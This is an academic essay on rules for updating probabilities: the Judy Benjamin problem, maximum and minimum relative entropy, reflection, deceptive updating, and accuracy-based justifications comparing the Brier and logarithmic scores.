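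For cases like Kate's, Douven and Romeijn use a weighted version of Bob's measure, in which a larger weight makes a probability harder to change. In their numerical example, the prior probability that Henry is the robber is 0.8, and the prior probability that he is the shooter is 0.2. The new information is that if he is the robber, the odds are 3 to 1 that he is the shooter. With equal weights, the probability that he is the robber falls to 0.71, and the probability that he is the shooter rises to 0.68. If the weight on the possibilities in which he shot the jeweller is a hundred times as large, the probability that he is the shooter stays at 0.20, and the probability that he is the robber falls to 0.13. Douven and Romeijn don't give a rule for choosing the weights and suggest that choosing them may be an art.

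This is sensible, but it weakens the case for any one measure. Inverse relative entropy gives 1/2 because it keeps the probability of Red fixed, and they chose this measure because they had already judged that the probability should stay fixed. The formula won't persuade a critic who doesn't share that judgement.

McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, has a good argument that the judgement depends on the wording. Suppose the officer has ruled out Red Second Company but none of the other areas. He could express this in two ways:

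1. If you are in Red territory, you are certainly not in the Second Company area.
2. If you are not in Red Headquarters, you are certainly not in Red Second Company.

If Judy leaves the probability of the "if" part alone, she keeps Blue at 1/2 after hearing the first sentence. After hearing the second, she keeps "not in Red Headquarters" at 3/4, and all of that goes to Blue because Red Second Company has been ruled out. With Bayes' rule she would get 2/3 either way. What she treats as irrelevant depends on the phrasing, as it did with the colour words for the counter in the bag. The argument applies only when the officer rules an area out completely, so a defender of 1/2 could accept 2/3 in that case and keep 1/2 for "3 to 1".

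### What else might the officer have said?

McCutcheon treats the officer as an expert whose probabilities Judy would adopt if she knew them. Her present probability for Blue should then equal the average of the probabilities she might have after hearing from him, a requirement known as reflection. If the officer always reports only the odds for the two Red areas, minimising relative entropy can raise her probability for Blue but never lower it. This violates reflection, and the bookmaker exploits the violation.

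One could reply that the officer also told Judy that he hadn't ruled out Blue. If he would have told her had he ruled it out, then one possible message would have lowered the probability of Blue to zero, so the others can raise it without violating reflection. McCutcheon shows that reflection still fails, assuming that larger areas are no more likely to be ruled out than smaller ones when the patrol isn't in them.

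Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern (1997) apply Bayes' rule to a larger set of possibilities. In McCutcheon's account of their argument, Judy starts by treating all the probability distributions the officer might have over the four areas as equally probable. The way he divides Red's probability between its two areas is then independent of how much probability he gives Red as a whole. His odds of 3 to 1 between those two areas therefore give her no information about Blue, and her probability for Blue stays at 1/2.

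This applies the principle of indifference again, and it has the same trouble with scales. Before the message, odds of exactly 3 to 1 have probability zero, so Judy has to allow a small tolerance and shrink it toward zero.

- If she supposes that the officer's conditional probability for Headquarters is very close to 3/4, her answer for Blue is 1/2.
- If she supposes that the officer's probability for Red Headquarters is very close to three times the one for Red Second Company, her answer is 2/3.

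Both readings describe the same message in the limit, as the tolerance approaches zero. They differ because a fixed tolerance for the conditional probability allows a narrower range of distributions when Red is improbable, while a fixed tolerance for the difference does not. McCutcheon works through the same conflict for the case where Red Second Company is ruled out. Grove and Halpern prefer the first reading because the officer reported a conditional probability.

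McCutcheon also finds their prior unrealistic. It makes the officer over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001, although an officer with conclusive evidence that the patrol is in Red territory would give Blue a probability below 0.001. The prior also doesn't allow for how much the officer knows. His probabilities should be close to Judy's if he knows little more than she does, and close to 0 or 1 if he knows a lot.

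McCutcheon includes this by simulating the officer's growing knowledge as a poker game. Four players, one for each area, start with $250 each and play for stakes of around 20 cents, with equal chances in every hand. A player's share of the money represents the officer's probability for that player's area, and a player who goes broke represents an area he has ruled out. A longer game means the officer may know more.

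| Longest game | Blue when the odds in Red are 3 to 1 | Blue when one Red area is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 hands | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| 250,000 hands | 0.492 | 0.653 |

The figures in the last column are slightly below 2/3 because of what McCutcheon calls regression to the mean. If one of two equally good poker players holds 98% of the chips, the other has a 2% chance of winning. Suppose we leave the room and later learn only that neither has gone broke. The player with fewer chips was in greater danger of going broke, so that player's chance of winning should now be above 2%. Similarly, Red Headquarters gains a little probability relative to Blue when both survive and Red Second Company doesn't.

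The simulation models one way to gain knowledge, and nobody has to accept it. Still, 0.527 and 0.492 come from the same prior and the same message, which makes it hard to believe that "3 to 1" has a single correct answer. McCutcheon draws the same conclusion.

### Does Judy assume that the officer left nothing out?

Judy's prior is uniform over the four areas, so 0.533 is also the maximum entropy answer. People often explain maximum entropy as an extension of the principle of insufficient reason, meant to keep Judy as uncertain as the news allows. On this explanation, the rise in Blue's probability is strange. The officer has told her something about where she would be in Red but nothing about where she would be in Blue. She can stay more uncertain overall by giving more probability to Blue, where the two areas are still equally likely. But knowing less about where she would be in Blue is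 no reason to think she is there.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends Judy by arguing that she is being charitable to the officer rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. She assumes that his report leaves out no relevant information. In a talk under the same title, Vasudevan adds that this one assumption is enough to make Judy's behaviour rational.

We can see how an assumption about the officer could make Blue more probable by using the long series behind Gibbs conditioning. Suppose there are a great many patrols, each as lost as Judy's, and every arrangement of them over the four areas is equally probable. The officer's figure then means that three quarters of the patrols that strayed into Red are in the Headquarters area.

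If nothing draws patrols to that area, an uneven split is a coincidence, and it is a bigger coincidence when more patrols are involved.

| Patrols in Red | Split | Probability of exactly this split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 12 | 9 and 3 | 1 in 19 |
| 40 | 30 and 10 | 1 in 1,300 |

The report is therefore evidence that fewer patrols strayed into Red than expected. As the number of patrols grows, the share in Blue is almost certain to be close to 0.533.

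Now suppose the officer knows something he doesn't mention, for instance that the only dry track on the Red side leads past the Headquarters area. Each stray patrol then has a 3/4 chance of ending up there. We would expect a 3 to 1 split however many patrols strayed, so with a great many patrols we learn almost nothing about their number from the report, and the share in Blue stays close to 1/2. To arrive at 0.533, Judy has to assume that the officer has left out nothing of this kind.

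This gives insufficient reason an unusual role. Judy applies it to the arrangements of patrols, not to her final probabilities, which are less even than her prior. Charity allows her to still treat all the arrangements that fit the report as equally probable, because an officer who knew a reason to favour some of them would have told her. Vasudevan thinks his account corrects a common misunderstanding of how maximum entropy and insufficient reason are related. On this reading, the misunderstanding would be that insufficient reason applies to the final probabilities.

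The patrols are only one way to turn charity into a calculation. They fit Vasudevan's view that maximum entropy rests on theorems about long series, such as the statistician Bruno de Finetti's. He showed that if the order of the cases in an endless series doesn't matter to someone, their probabilities match those of someone who takes the cases to be independent, with chances that may be unknown. Vasudevan hopes such theorems can justify reasoning from symmetry and reasoning from experience within one framework.

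But De Finetti's theorem doesn't make all the arrangements equally probable. Judy might be unsure of the chance that a stray patrol reaches the Headquarters area, just as the voter was unsure which of two moods the electorate was in. With many patrols, the share in Blue would then stay near 1/2 again. So her charitable reading of the radio message has to include the belief that the chance was even from the start, which is a lot to read into it.

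It also seems odd to believe this about the officer. People who quote odds of 3 to 1 usually have a reason for them, and here the patrol has just described its route. If something in the description pointed to the Headquarters area, the split is not a coincidence. Vasudevan's assumption makes sense for an informant who passes on a bare statistic, but less sense for one who reasons from evidence and reports only the conclusion.

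Judy can even arrive at a probability of 1/2 for Blue if she charitably assumes that the officer leaves out nothing relevant. He would then presumably have told her if his evidence bore on whether the patrol was in Red or Blue. She could infer from his silence that it doesn't, and that his message was equally probable in both territories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Blue then stays at 1/2. If she moves to 0.533, she is treating the message as about 12% less probable in Red than in Blue, and the officer gave her no reason for that.

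McCutcheon disputes Vasudevan's reading. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* re-examines the example that led Vasudevan to the idea of charity and adds a new one, which favours Douven and Romeijn and so inverse relative entropy. McCutcheon concludes that "leaves out no relevant information" is not the best description of what someone assumes by minimising relative entropy, and offers a different account of the hidden assumptions. Both sides agree that Judy would have to believe more than the officer told her for 0.533 to be right, but they disagree about what else she would have to believe.

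Stefan Lukits (2014), whom Wroński cites as a defender of the maximum entropy answer, also relies on a count. He divides the map into many small pieces of equal size and considers every collection of pieces that contains three times as many from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. If all these collections are equally probable, the share of Blue pieces in them averages more than half, which supports the direction of the maximum entropy answer. As the pieces get smaller, this average approaches about 0.55 for odds of 3 to 1, and that limit approaches 2/3 as the odds become more extreme. Counting arrangements of patrols gives a slightly different number, and Judy has no more reason to be indifferent among collections of pieces than among arrangements of patrols.

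### How much of this depends on the measure?

The rise in Blue comes from particular measures, and minimal change as such doesn't require it. With inverse relative entropy Blue stays where it was. It can even fall. The sum of prior²/new over the four areas, less 1, is an f-divergence too, with f(x) = 1/x − 1, and minimising it takes Blue down to 0.464. As the officer's figure approaches 1, this measure takes Blue all the way to zero, which is hard to take seriously, but it meets the definition as well as the others do. Someone who objects only to Judy's wishful thinking can therefore keep minimal change and choose another measure. (Benjamin Eva, Stephan Hartmann and Soroush Rafiee Rad do this, with an argument from accuracy.)

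The measures disagree because the message does not fix the probability of Red. Judy can determine that probability without any measure of distance if she treats the message as equally probable in Red and in Blue, as the patient did with partial and complete improvement. But she can do this only if she has no idea which territory would make the officer more likely to send the message. Some writers, including Leendert Huisman, doubt that a unique rational answer exists.

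A better measure doesn't help with McCutcheon's other point, that the right answer depends on what else the officer might have said. Suppose Judy knows that he would either rule out one of the two Red areas or call them equally likely. If she is in Blue, he rules out each Red area with probability 1/4 and calls them equally likely with probability 1/2. If she is in one of the Red areas, he rules out the other with probability 1/4 and otherwise calls them equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Blue rises to 2/3 when he rules out an area and falls to 0.4 when he calls them equally likely. But Judy already thought the Red areas were equally likely, so her prior is in the information set for that report, and every minimal-change rule, including the one that minimises inverse relative entropy, leaves Blue at 0.5.

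## Can minimal change agree with Bayes' rule on a larger set of possibilities?

A woman is about to draw a ball from an urn. She knows that either 40% or 70% of the balls are black and considers the two equally likely, so her probability for black is 0.55. An attendant who knows the urn and always tells the truth says that black is at least as likely as white. This rules out 40%, so by Bayes' rule she moves to 0.7. Minimal change leaves her at 0.55, because that already makes black at least as likely as white.

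Her neighbour also gives black a probability of 0.55, but he has counted the balls in his urn and 55% of them are black. The attendant's statement gives him no new information, so he is right to keep his probability at 0.55. Minimal change treats these two people alike because it uses only their probabilities for the colours. The woman doesn't need minimal change, because what she knows about the urn gives her likelihoods for what the attendant might say. Someone who has only the probability of 0.55 might still hope that minimal change gives the answer they would have reached with a full joint prior.

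We can test this hope by asking what else the attendant might have said.

| Attendant's statement | Bayes' rule | Minimal change |
|---|---|---|
| Black is at least as likely as white | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| White is at least as likely as black | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Before he speaks, the woman thinks the two statements equally likely. With those weights, the Bayesian answers average 0.55, which is her prior, but the minimal-change answers average 0.525. Other weights would not raise the minimal-change average to 0.55 unless she were certain of hearing the first statement. Another measure of distance would not raise it to 0.55 either, because she always stays at 0.55 after the first statement and always moves to 0.5 or below after the second.

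### What agreement requires

This is the reflection requirement from the Judy Benjamin problem, that a prior should equal the average of the beliefs one might have after the news. Anyone who conditions on messages satisfies it. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves the converse for finite lists of possibilities. If the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, then one can build a larger space in which each posterior comes from conditioning on some proposition, though the decision maker may be unable to put that proposition into words. In this space, each message's probability is its weight in the average, and the probability of a message and a state together is that weight times the state's probability after the message.

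The patient who kept her odds inside "improvement" passes this test. Suppose the trial was equally likely to report a probability of improvement of 0.8 or 0.2. Jeffrey's rule gives her probabilities of (0.2, 0.48, 0.32) in the first case and (0.8, 0.12, 0.08) in the second, and the average of the two is her prior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Diaconis and Zabell showed that on a finite list, any single change from one distribution to another can come from conditioning on a larger set of possibilities, as long as no state goes from zero to a positive probability. For example, the voter's move from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) would follow from Bayes' rule if she thought the forecaster would make this comparison with probability 0.15 when A was going to win, 0.075 when B was, and 0.1 when C was. With those probabilities, she would have moved to about (0.189, 0.411, 0.4) if she had heard nothing.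 So we can't tell from one update whether a rule conflicts with Bayes' rule, and have to look at how the rule responds to everything the person might have heard.

### A die with a known expected score

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony (1971) argued that maximum entropy fails this kind of test. They wrote about physical systems with known energy levels, but the same difficulty arises with a die. A woman knows only that a die has six faces, and she gives each a probability of 1/6. She is about to learn its expected score.

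Under maximum entropy, the new probability of face i is proportional to rⁱ, where r is above 1 if the expected score is above 3.5 and below 1 if it is below 3.5. To compare faces 1 and 6 with faces 2 and 5, we can subtract:

(r + r⁶) − (r² + r⁵) = r(1 − r)(1 − r⁴)

The two brackets always have the same sign, so faces 1 and 6 are together more probable than faces 2 and 5 unless r = 1. In the same way, 2 and 5 are together more probable than 3 and 4. Faces 1 and 6 therefore have more than a third of the probability whenever the expected score is not 3.5.

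The table gives the new probability that the die lands on 1 or 6. Scores below 3.5 give the same results as scores equally far above it.

| Expected score | Relative entropy | Inverse relative entropy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.333 |
| 4.5 | 0.402 | 0.463 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.613 | 0.400 |

Now suppose that the woman also has probabilities for the possible expected scores and wants to agree with Bayes' rule.

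1. Her probability for "1 or 6" is 1/3 before the news.
2. This must be the average of the probabilities she might have afterwards, weighted by how likely she finds each expected score.
3. None of those probabilities is below 1/3, and only an expected score of 3.5 leaves it at exactly 1/3.
4. So she must already be certain that the expected score is 3.5.

But she gave each face 1/6 because she knew nothing about the die. Her ignorance is no reason to be certain that its expected score is 3.5, just as Laplace's ignorance about the two players was no reason to think they were equally good.

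Gaifman and Vasudevan report that the original proof required one of the outcomes to equal the average, as 3 does on a die numbered from 1 to 5. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) extended the argument to every quantity with at least three different values, including the roll of an ordinary die.

Switching to inverse relative entropy makes things worse. The new probabilities are proportional to 1/(c − i) for some constant c, and this curve also bends upwards at both ends. Squared distance does better because it changes the probabilities along a straight line, so the combined probability of 1 and 6 stays at 1/3 until one of the two probabilities reaches zero, at an expected score of 2.33 or 4.67. A woman who is sure that the expected score lies between these limits, and whose own estimate of it is 3.5, could minimise squared distance and agree with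 Bayes' rule. The f-divergence with f(x) = (x − 1)² gives the same answers here, since her prior is uniform. But when the prior is not uniform, squared distance can give the wrong answer even for an ordinary event, as it did for the patient, so this agreement is hardly a reason to adopt it.

Tribus and Motroni defended maximum entropy in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replying that the result shows no inconsistency and demonstrates that the method agrees with Bayes' equation. Accepting step 4 does restore agreement, but then the woman has to claim knowledge of the die that she doesn't have. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, maintained that the difficulty was "verging on inconsistency".

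Friedman and Shimony had suggested a better reply themselves. The woman could deny that "the expected score is 4.5" has a probability for her at all. They found this promising, but thought it would need an account of which propositions a person can reasonably have degrees of belief in. Jaynes answered that no deep analysis was necessary, because such a probability is undefined until someone specifies the propositions and the sample space. If so, the woman has no joint prior to violate. This fits the original reason for wanting minimal change, which was that nobody had likelihoods for the message.

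### Deceptive updating

Gaifman and Vasudevan try to rule this out with an argument that needs no probabilities for the messages. They call an updating method deceptive if there is an event that becomes less probable after every piece of news that changes the probabilities. Maximum entropy is deceptive for the die, because the probability of "2, 3, 4 or 5" starts at 2/3 and falls after any such news.

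Suppose the expected score is already written on a piece of paper, and the woman knows how her method works. If she takes seriously the possibility that the paper will change her beliefs, she already knows that her probability for "2, 3, 4 or 5" may have to fall and can't rise, so 2/3 is not really her degree of belief. She can know this without saying how probable any particular score is. If she dismisses the possibility that the paper will change her beliefs, she has no reason to read it.

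Teddy Seidenfeld had extended the earlier criticism to news about conditional probabilities. If the prior gives every state a positive probability, minimizing relative entropy lowers the probability of the condition whenever it changes the prior at all, as it did with Judy Benjamin's probability for Red. Gaifman and Vasudevan give a new proof that also covers the f-divergence with f(x) = (x − 1)². That measure can therefore agree with Bayes' rule on moderate expected scores but not on conditional probabilities. Inverse relative entropy does the reverse, since it keeps Judy's probability for Red at 1/2 but disagrees with Bayes' rule in the die example.

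Minimising relative entropy is not deceptive for every quantity. Take a three-sided die numbered 1, 2 and 4. No set of faces gets less probable whatever expected score the woman learns. (Gaifman and Vasudevan's own example, a six-sided die numbered 1 to 5 and 7, doesn't work, because faces 2, 4 and 5 together always lose probability.) They regard deceptiveness as a worse fault than merely having no joint prior that fits. However, a slightly more complicated bet reveals the same trouble with the three-sided die. The bet pays $2 on a 1, costs $3 on a 2 and pays $1 on a 4. Its value is zero if the faces are equally probable, and after any other expected score it is proportional to

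2r − 3r² + r⁴ = r(r − 1)²(r + 2)

which is always positive. If the woman learns that the expected score is 3.36, for instance, the bet is worth about 36 cents to her. She knows this before she hears the score, and yet she values the bet at nothing. One can construct such a bet for any three different scores, so here the two faults don't differ much in practice.

Gaifman and Vasudevan nevertheless defend Jaynes himself. In their reading, he uses maximum entropy to choose a prior and then relies on conditioning. If the evidence later shows that he left out a physical influence, he discards the prior and chooses another. He also has physical information about the die. Carving the spots into ivory removes weight that the paint doesn't replace. Opposite faces differ by one, three or five spots, so Jaynes expects their probabilities to differ in the same proportions. He adds an assumption about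 how dice are made, which makes the outer faces more probable still. A person who knows all this has a reason to look at the expected score, and already believes that faces 2 to 5 together have a probability of at most 2/3.

Without such knowledge, choosing a prior is no safer than updating one. Suppose we paint the numbers 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3 on the faces with one to six spots, respectively. If the woman learns that the expected number of spots is 4.5, maximum entropy gives the faces with one and six spots a joint probability of 0.402. If she learns instead that the expected painted number is 4.5, it gives them 0.280. She can decide in advance whether this probability will be above or below 1/3 by choosing which average to ask for. Gaifman and Vasudevan call this "shifty" and compare it with Bertrand's paradox.

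This defence works for Jaynes, but it is of little use to the voter or the patient, who have priors and want to update them.

### When the possible messages are fixed

Grünwald and Halpern start from a known list of possible messages and ask when a person who ignores the list still gets the answer she would get by conditioning on the message she received. They assume that the messages are accurate, so if a message gives an event a probability of 0.8, the event has that probability given that message.

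| Possible messages | When the simple method gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| Events that never overlap | Conditioning on the event: always |
| Events that may overlap | Conditioning on the event: if the message is equally likely in every state of that event |
| Probabilities for the cells of a partition | Jeffrey's rule: if the message is equally likely in every state of a cell |
| One of two messages about the probabilities of two overlapping events | Minimising relative entropy: only if both messages reduce to Jeffrey's rule |

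The last row is new. A message that gives probabilities for two overlapping events reduces to Jeffrey's rule if updating on one of the probabilities also brings the other to its stated value. This requires a numerical coincidence, so Grünwald and Halpern conclude that minimizing relative entropy almost never gives the right answer in this setting.

The two fair coins show why. Suppose the woman thinks they are unrelated, and a workshop is going to tell her either that each coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or that each does with probability 0.2. Relative entropy keeps the coins unrelated after either message, so the probability that they match becomes 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. She knows in advance that she will end up at 0.68, but her prior probability of a match is 0.5. She has overlooked that the coins are more likely to match if the workshop bends both in the same direction.

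But the failure comes from the list of possible messages. Suppose the workshop could also report 0.8 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, or the reverse. Either report would lower the probability that the coins match to 0.32. If all four messages are equally likely, that probability again averages 0.5, and minimizing relative entropy gives the right answer every time. Grünwald and Halpern's theorem covers only two possible messages, so it doesn't rule this out. With the die, by contrast, adding more expected scores to the list never removes the failure.

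Grünwald and Halpern also describe a large class of cases in which relative entropy does well, where the new information is the average of many observed outcomes. This is Gibbs conditioning again, and one of the papers they cite for it is Brian Skyrms's *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization*. Gibbs conditioning requires independent outcomes with known chances, so it doesn't help the woman with the urn or the woman with the die.

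For other cases, Grünwald and Halpern mention the alternative of ignoring the extra information, which people often do informally. They report that in many situations this does better, in a precise sense, than conditioning, Jeffrey's rule or relative entropy applied without regard to the possible messages.

### Supposing instead of learning

Skyrms offers a way to accept these results and still keep the method. *Updating, supposing, and maxent* (1987) distinguishes a rule for updating one's probabilities from a rule for supposing, which takes us from one set of chances to another. Skyrms finds maximum entropy unsatisfactory for updating because it violates the standards of coherence over time. He finds it reasonable for supposing, and the features that suit it to supposing also make it unsuitable for updating.

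In the urn example, the two roles give different answers. The woman might ask what the chance of drawing black would be if black were at least as likely as white. If 70% of the balls are black, the chance stays at 70%. If only 40% are, the smallest change raises it to 50%. She finds the two cases equally likely, so under this supposition she expects a chance of 60%. If she instead learns from the attendant that black is at least as likely as white, she rules out the 40% case, and her probability of black becomes 70%. Minimal change applied to her own probability leaves it at 55%, which matches neither result.

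Supposing also doesn't need to satisfy reflection. Someone who designs loaded dice can start from a fair one and ask what the chances would be if the expected score were 4.5, 4 or 2.5. Each time, faces 1 and 6 together get a probability of more than 1/3. This gives the designer no reason to doubt that the present die is fair, because a supposition isn't evidence. It is also sensible for supposing something already true to change nothing. In learning, however, the same feature left the woman at 0.55 when she should have moved to 0.7.

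This seems a good account of what relative entropy is for, but accepting it means conceding the critics' main point. The voter heard from a forecaster that A was at least as likely to win as B, rather than supposing it.

### Almost any rule is Bayesian for someone

Dominiak and colleagues showed that almost any updating rule is Bayes' rule for some choice of likelihoods. This "anything goes" result appears to contradict much of the criticism above. Its main condition is that learning an event lowers the probability of every state outside the event and no state inside it. Minimal change by any f-divergence meets this condition, so we need to explain why the woman with the die can't find a joint prior.

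The answer depends on which messages are allowed. The theorem assumes a finite list that includes every event as a possible message, whereas the argument about the die allowed only expected scores. Finding a joint prior requires solving one equation for each state, with the probabilities of the messages as unknowns, and including every event provides plenty of unknowns. The events also provide posteriors in every direction from the prior, so the responses to them can balance any response to a new message, however odd, if that message is improbable enough.

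The joint prior below makes maximum entropy agree with Bayes' rule for the die. It includes two expected scores and two events about the throw she is interested in.

| Message | Probability of the message | "1 or 6" after the message |
|---|---|---|
| The expected score is 4.5 | 0.415 | 0.402 |
| The expected score is 2.5 | 0.415 | 0.402 |
| The die landed on 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0.138 | 0 |
| The die landed on 3 or 4 | 0.032 | 0 |

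The last column averages 1/3, and each single face averages 1/6. With this joint prior, hearing any expected score is evidence for a 1 or a 6, because if the die had landed on a middle face, the woman might have heard one of the other two messages. The result therefore shows that Friedman and Shimony's conclusion depends on which messages she thinks possible, but it doesn't refute them.

This weakens the case against minimal change as a general method. Minimizing relative entropy conflicts with Bayes' rule only for a Bayesian who expects messages of a certain kind and no others. The criticism still fully applies when someone does expect only those messages. If the woman has asked for the expected score and knows that she will receive it, she can't add "the die landed on 3 or 4" to the list of possible messages to make her method agree with Bayes' rule. The same is true of the urn, where the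 attendant was always going to make one of two comparisons.

Defenders of minimal change lose more, because they might have hoped to show that the method is Bayes' rule applied by someone who can't describe the larger space. Huttegger holds that a set of possible changes is, at least to a first approximation, epistemically irrational if it could not come from conditioning. But almost every rule can pass that test with a suitable list of messages, so passing it does not set minimal change apart. Dominiak and colleagues give the example of a person who hears that an event has happened and adds only a little probability to each state in it. If she learns that a die has landed on an even number, she may raise each even face from 0.167 to 0.170 and still count as a Bayesian. The neutral and radical rules for comparisons also pass, as do Alice and Bob, who adopted different estimates after the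 same news.

Dominiak and colleagues conclude that something other than Bayes' rule has to restrict how people respond to general information, and they propose minimal change. Their theorem supports the conclusion but is no reason to prefer minimal change to the other rules it allows. A defender could supply one by showing that the joint prior behind minimal change is sensible. For the die, this would mean explaining why the woman should have assigned the last two messages in the table a total probability of 0.17 beforehand. If she can explain that, she has likelihoods and can use Bayes' rule directly.

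## Can minimal change be justified by accuracy or by caution?

Almost any way of updating agrees with Bayes' rule for some joint prior, so a defender of minimal change needs another reason to recommend it. Minimal change might serve a goal that people already have, such as holding accurate beliefs or being safe in the worst case. There are arguments from both goals, and neither requires assigning equal probabilities to anything.

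### Scoring beliefs

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to someone's probabilities once we know which state is true. The patient's prior was 0.5 for no improvement, 0.3 for partial improvement and 0.2 for complete improvement. Suppose she improves partially.

- The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability she gave to the true state, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.20.
- The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts, adds up the squared errors for all the states, here 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78.

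Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a person who calculates expected penalties with her own probabilities always expects a lower penalty from them than from any others. So without new evidence, a wish for accuracy gives her no reason to change her probabilities.

The trial leaves the patient with many distributions that give improvement a probability of 0.8. To follow the accuracy argument, she works out the expected penalty of each one from her prior and adopts the one with the lowest. With the logarithmic score, this expected penalty is −Σ prior × ln(new). If we subtract the expected penalty of the prior itself, which is the same whatever she adopts, we get

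Σ prior × ln(prior/new)

This is inverse relative entropy. With the Brier score, the same subtraction gives the squared distance, Σ (new − prior)², so choosing a measure of distance amounts to choosing a scoring rule.

| New beliefs | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), Jeffrey's rule | **1.2528** | 0.7568 |
| (0.2, 0.45, 0.35), 0.15 added to each | 1.2542 | **0.7550** |

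### Giving up Jeffrey's rule

In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept the Brier answer and reject Jeffrey's rule. They had argued in a companion paper that every measure of inaccuracy except the quadratic ones, such as Brier's, leads to dilemmas. Their rule adds the same amount to the probability of every state in a cell, so the probabilities in the patient example become (0.2, 0.45, 0.35). If the adjustment would make a state's probability negative, that state gets zero and the others in its cell absorb the difference.

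In their example, someone sees a person in the distance who must be Paul, Jeff or Taj, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Paul and Jeff are men and Taj is a woman. A better look lowers the probability that the person is male to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives (1/5, 3/10, 1/2) and the new rule gives (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). The expected Brier penalties are 0.780 and 0.778, so Jeffrey's rule costs very little here even by their own standard. (A 2009 version of the paper prints 35/54, about 0.65, for the new rule, but the terms it lists add up to 7/9.)

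The new rule also makes a jump when the probability of a state reaches zero. If the patient learns that improvement is certain, Leitgeb and Pettigrew have her drop "no improvement" from the list of states before she works out the expected penalties, which gives the Bayesian answer of (0, 0.6, 0.4). If she learns instead that improvement has a probability of 0.999, all three states stay on the list and she moves to about (0.001, 0.55, 0.45). They consider this appropriate because ruling a state out is a different kind of learning from giving it a low probability. It is still strange that the last thousandth of probability changes the odds of partial to complete improvement from 1.2 to 1.5.

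Levinstein (2012), in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, gives an example of how serious this problem can be. In it, you are almost sure that the car behind a door is blue, and almost sure that ghosts don't exist. You think the two questions are unrelated.

| | Blue, ghosts | Blue, no ghosts | Red, ghosts | Red, no ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.000476 | 0.95 | 0.000025 | 0.0495 |
| After adding equal amounts | 0 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.520 |
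| After Jeffrey's rule | 0.000005 | 0.009995 | 0.000495 | 0.989505 |

The door opens, and in fairly good light you come to believe with probability 0.99 that the car is red. The rule adds 0.47 to each of the two states in which the car is red, so your probability for ghosts rises from 0.0005 to 0.47. If you had become certain that the car was red, that probability would have stayed at 0.0005.

One could keep the Brier score and still get Jeffrey's rule by requiring the odds inside each cell to stay the same. Levinstein rejects this requirement because a person who follows it accepts beliefs she expects to be less accurate, just to preserve some old odds. He instead gives up the Brier score and proves that the logarithmic score leads to Jeffrey's rule without the added requirement.

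### A case for inverse relative entropy

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, turn this into an argument for a single measure. They want updating to agree with Jeffrey's rule, which they take as a reason to minimise an f-divergence. They also want the new beliefs to have the lowest expected penalty under some strictly proper score. Every such score produces a Bregman divergence, one of a family of measures that includes squared distance. On a finite list, the only measure in both families is relative entropy. Because the prior supplies the weights in the expected penalty, the measure has to be the inverse form, D(prior‖new).

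This result settles a choice that the axioms for distance measures left open, without assuming that the logarithmic score is the right one. Eva and colleagues present it as new evidence for that score. But someone who already prefers the Brier score can instead use that preference as a reason to give up Jeffrey's rule, as Leitgeb and Pettigrew did.

The ghost example makes this hard to accept. We think your opinion about ghosts should not change because the car would have looked just as red with or without them, which is the condition of equal likelihoods within a cell. If you thought that ghosts sometimes make blue cars look red, you would have to reconsider that opinion. So although Eva and colleagues also cite betting arguments for Jeffrey's rule, the most natural reason to insist on it here is indifference about the message, which has little to do with accuracy.

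The logarithmic score works only for people whose probabilities already add up to 1, so it can't be used to show why they should. Someone who gave each of three states a "probability" of 1 would have a penalty of zero whatever happened. According to *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021), some accuracy measures in the literature can be used to prove that beliefs should be probabilities and others to prove that people should condition on what they learn, but none can be used for both.

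Considerations of accuracy also don't determine what a person has learned. Eva and colleagues imagine a scientist, Lena, who strongly expects a certain experimental result, although all her hypotheses make it unlikely. An assistant discovers a miscalculation, and one of the hypotheses turns out to make the result very likely. Lena should now find that hypothesis more probable. But if she represents the news only as a new conditional probability, minimizing inverse relative entropy leaves the hypothesis's probability unchanged. Eva and colleagues respond by separating the rule for updating from the interpretation of what one has learned. The distinction is fair, but it means that the reason for raising the hypothesis's probability has to come from the interpretation. Leitgeb and Pettigrew similarly call the restrictions on new beliefs "extra-logical" and say that their theory has no room for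 justifying them.

### Why trust the old probabilities?

The patient has just accepted that improvement has a probability of 0.8, yet she compares her options by expected penalties calculated with her old probability of 0.5. Levinstein admits that there is something odd about relying on a prior one knows is out of date.

She can't just switch to better weights. If she calculates the expected penalties using some distribution in the information set, that same distribution will have the lowest expected penalty under a strictly proper score, so she would already need to know which distribution to adopt.

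The objection matters less when the outdated number drops out of the calculation. Suppose she keeps her old odds of 3 to 2 between partial and complete improvement, but uses a different probability of improvement to work out the expected penalties. The table shows the new probability of partial improvement she would reach.

| Probability of improvement used in the calculation | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
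|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 (her prior) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Her answer under the logarithmic score depends only on the odds among the possibilities within "improvement", which the trial did not contradict, while her answer under the Brier score depends on the probability she has just given up. This seems to me a better objection to the Brier answer than the ghost example, because it doesn't rely on the result looking strange.

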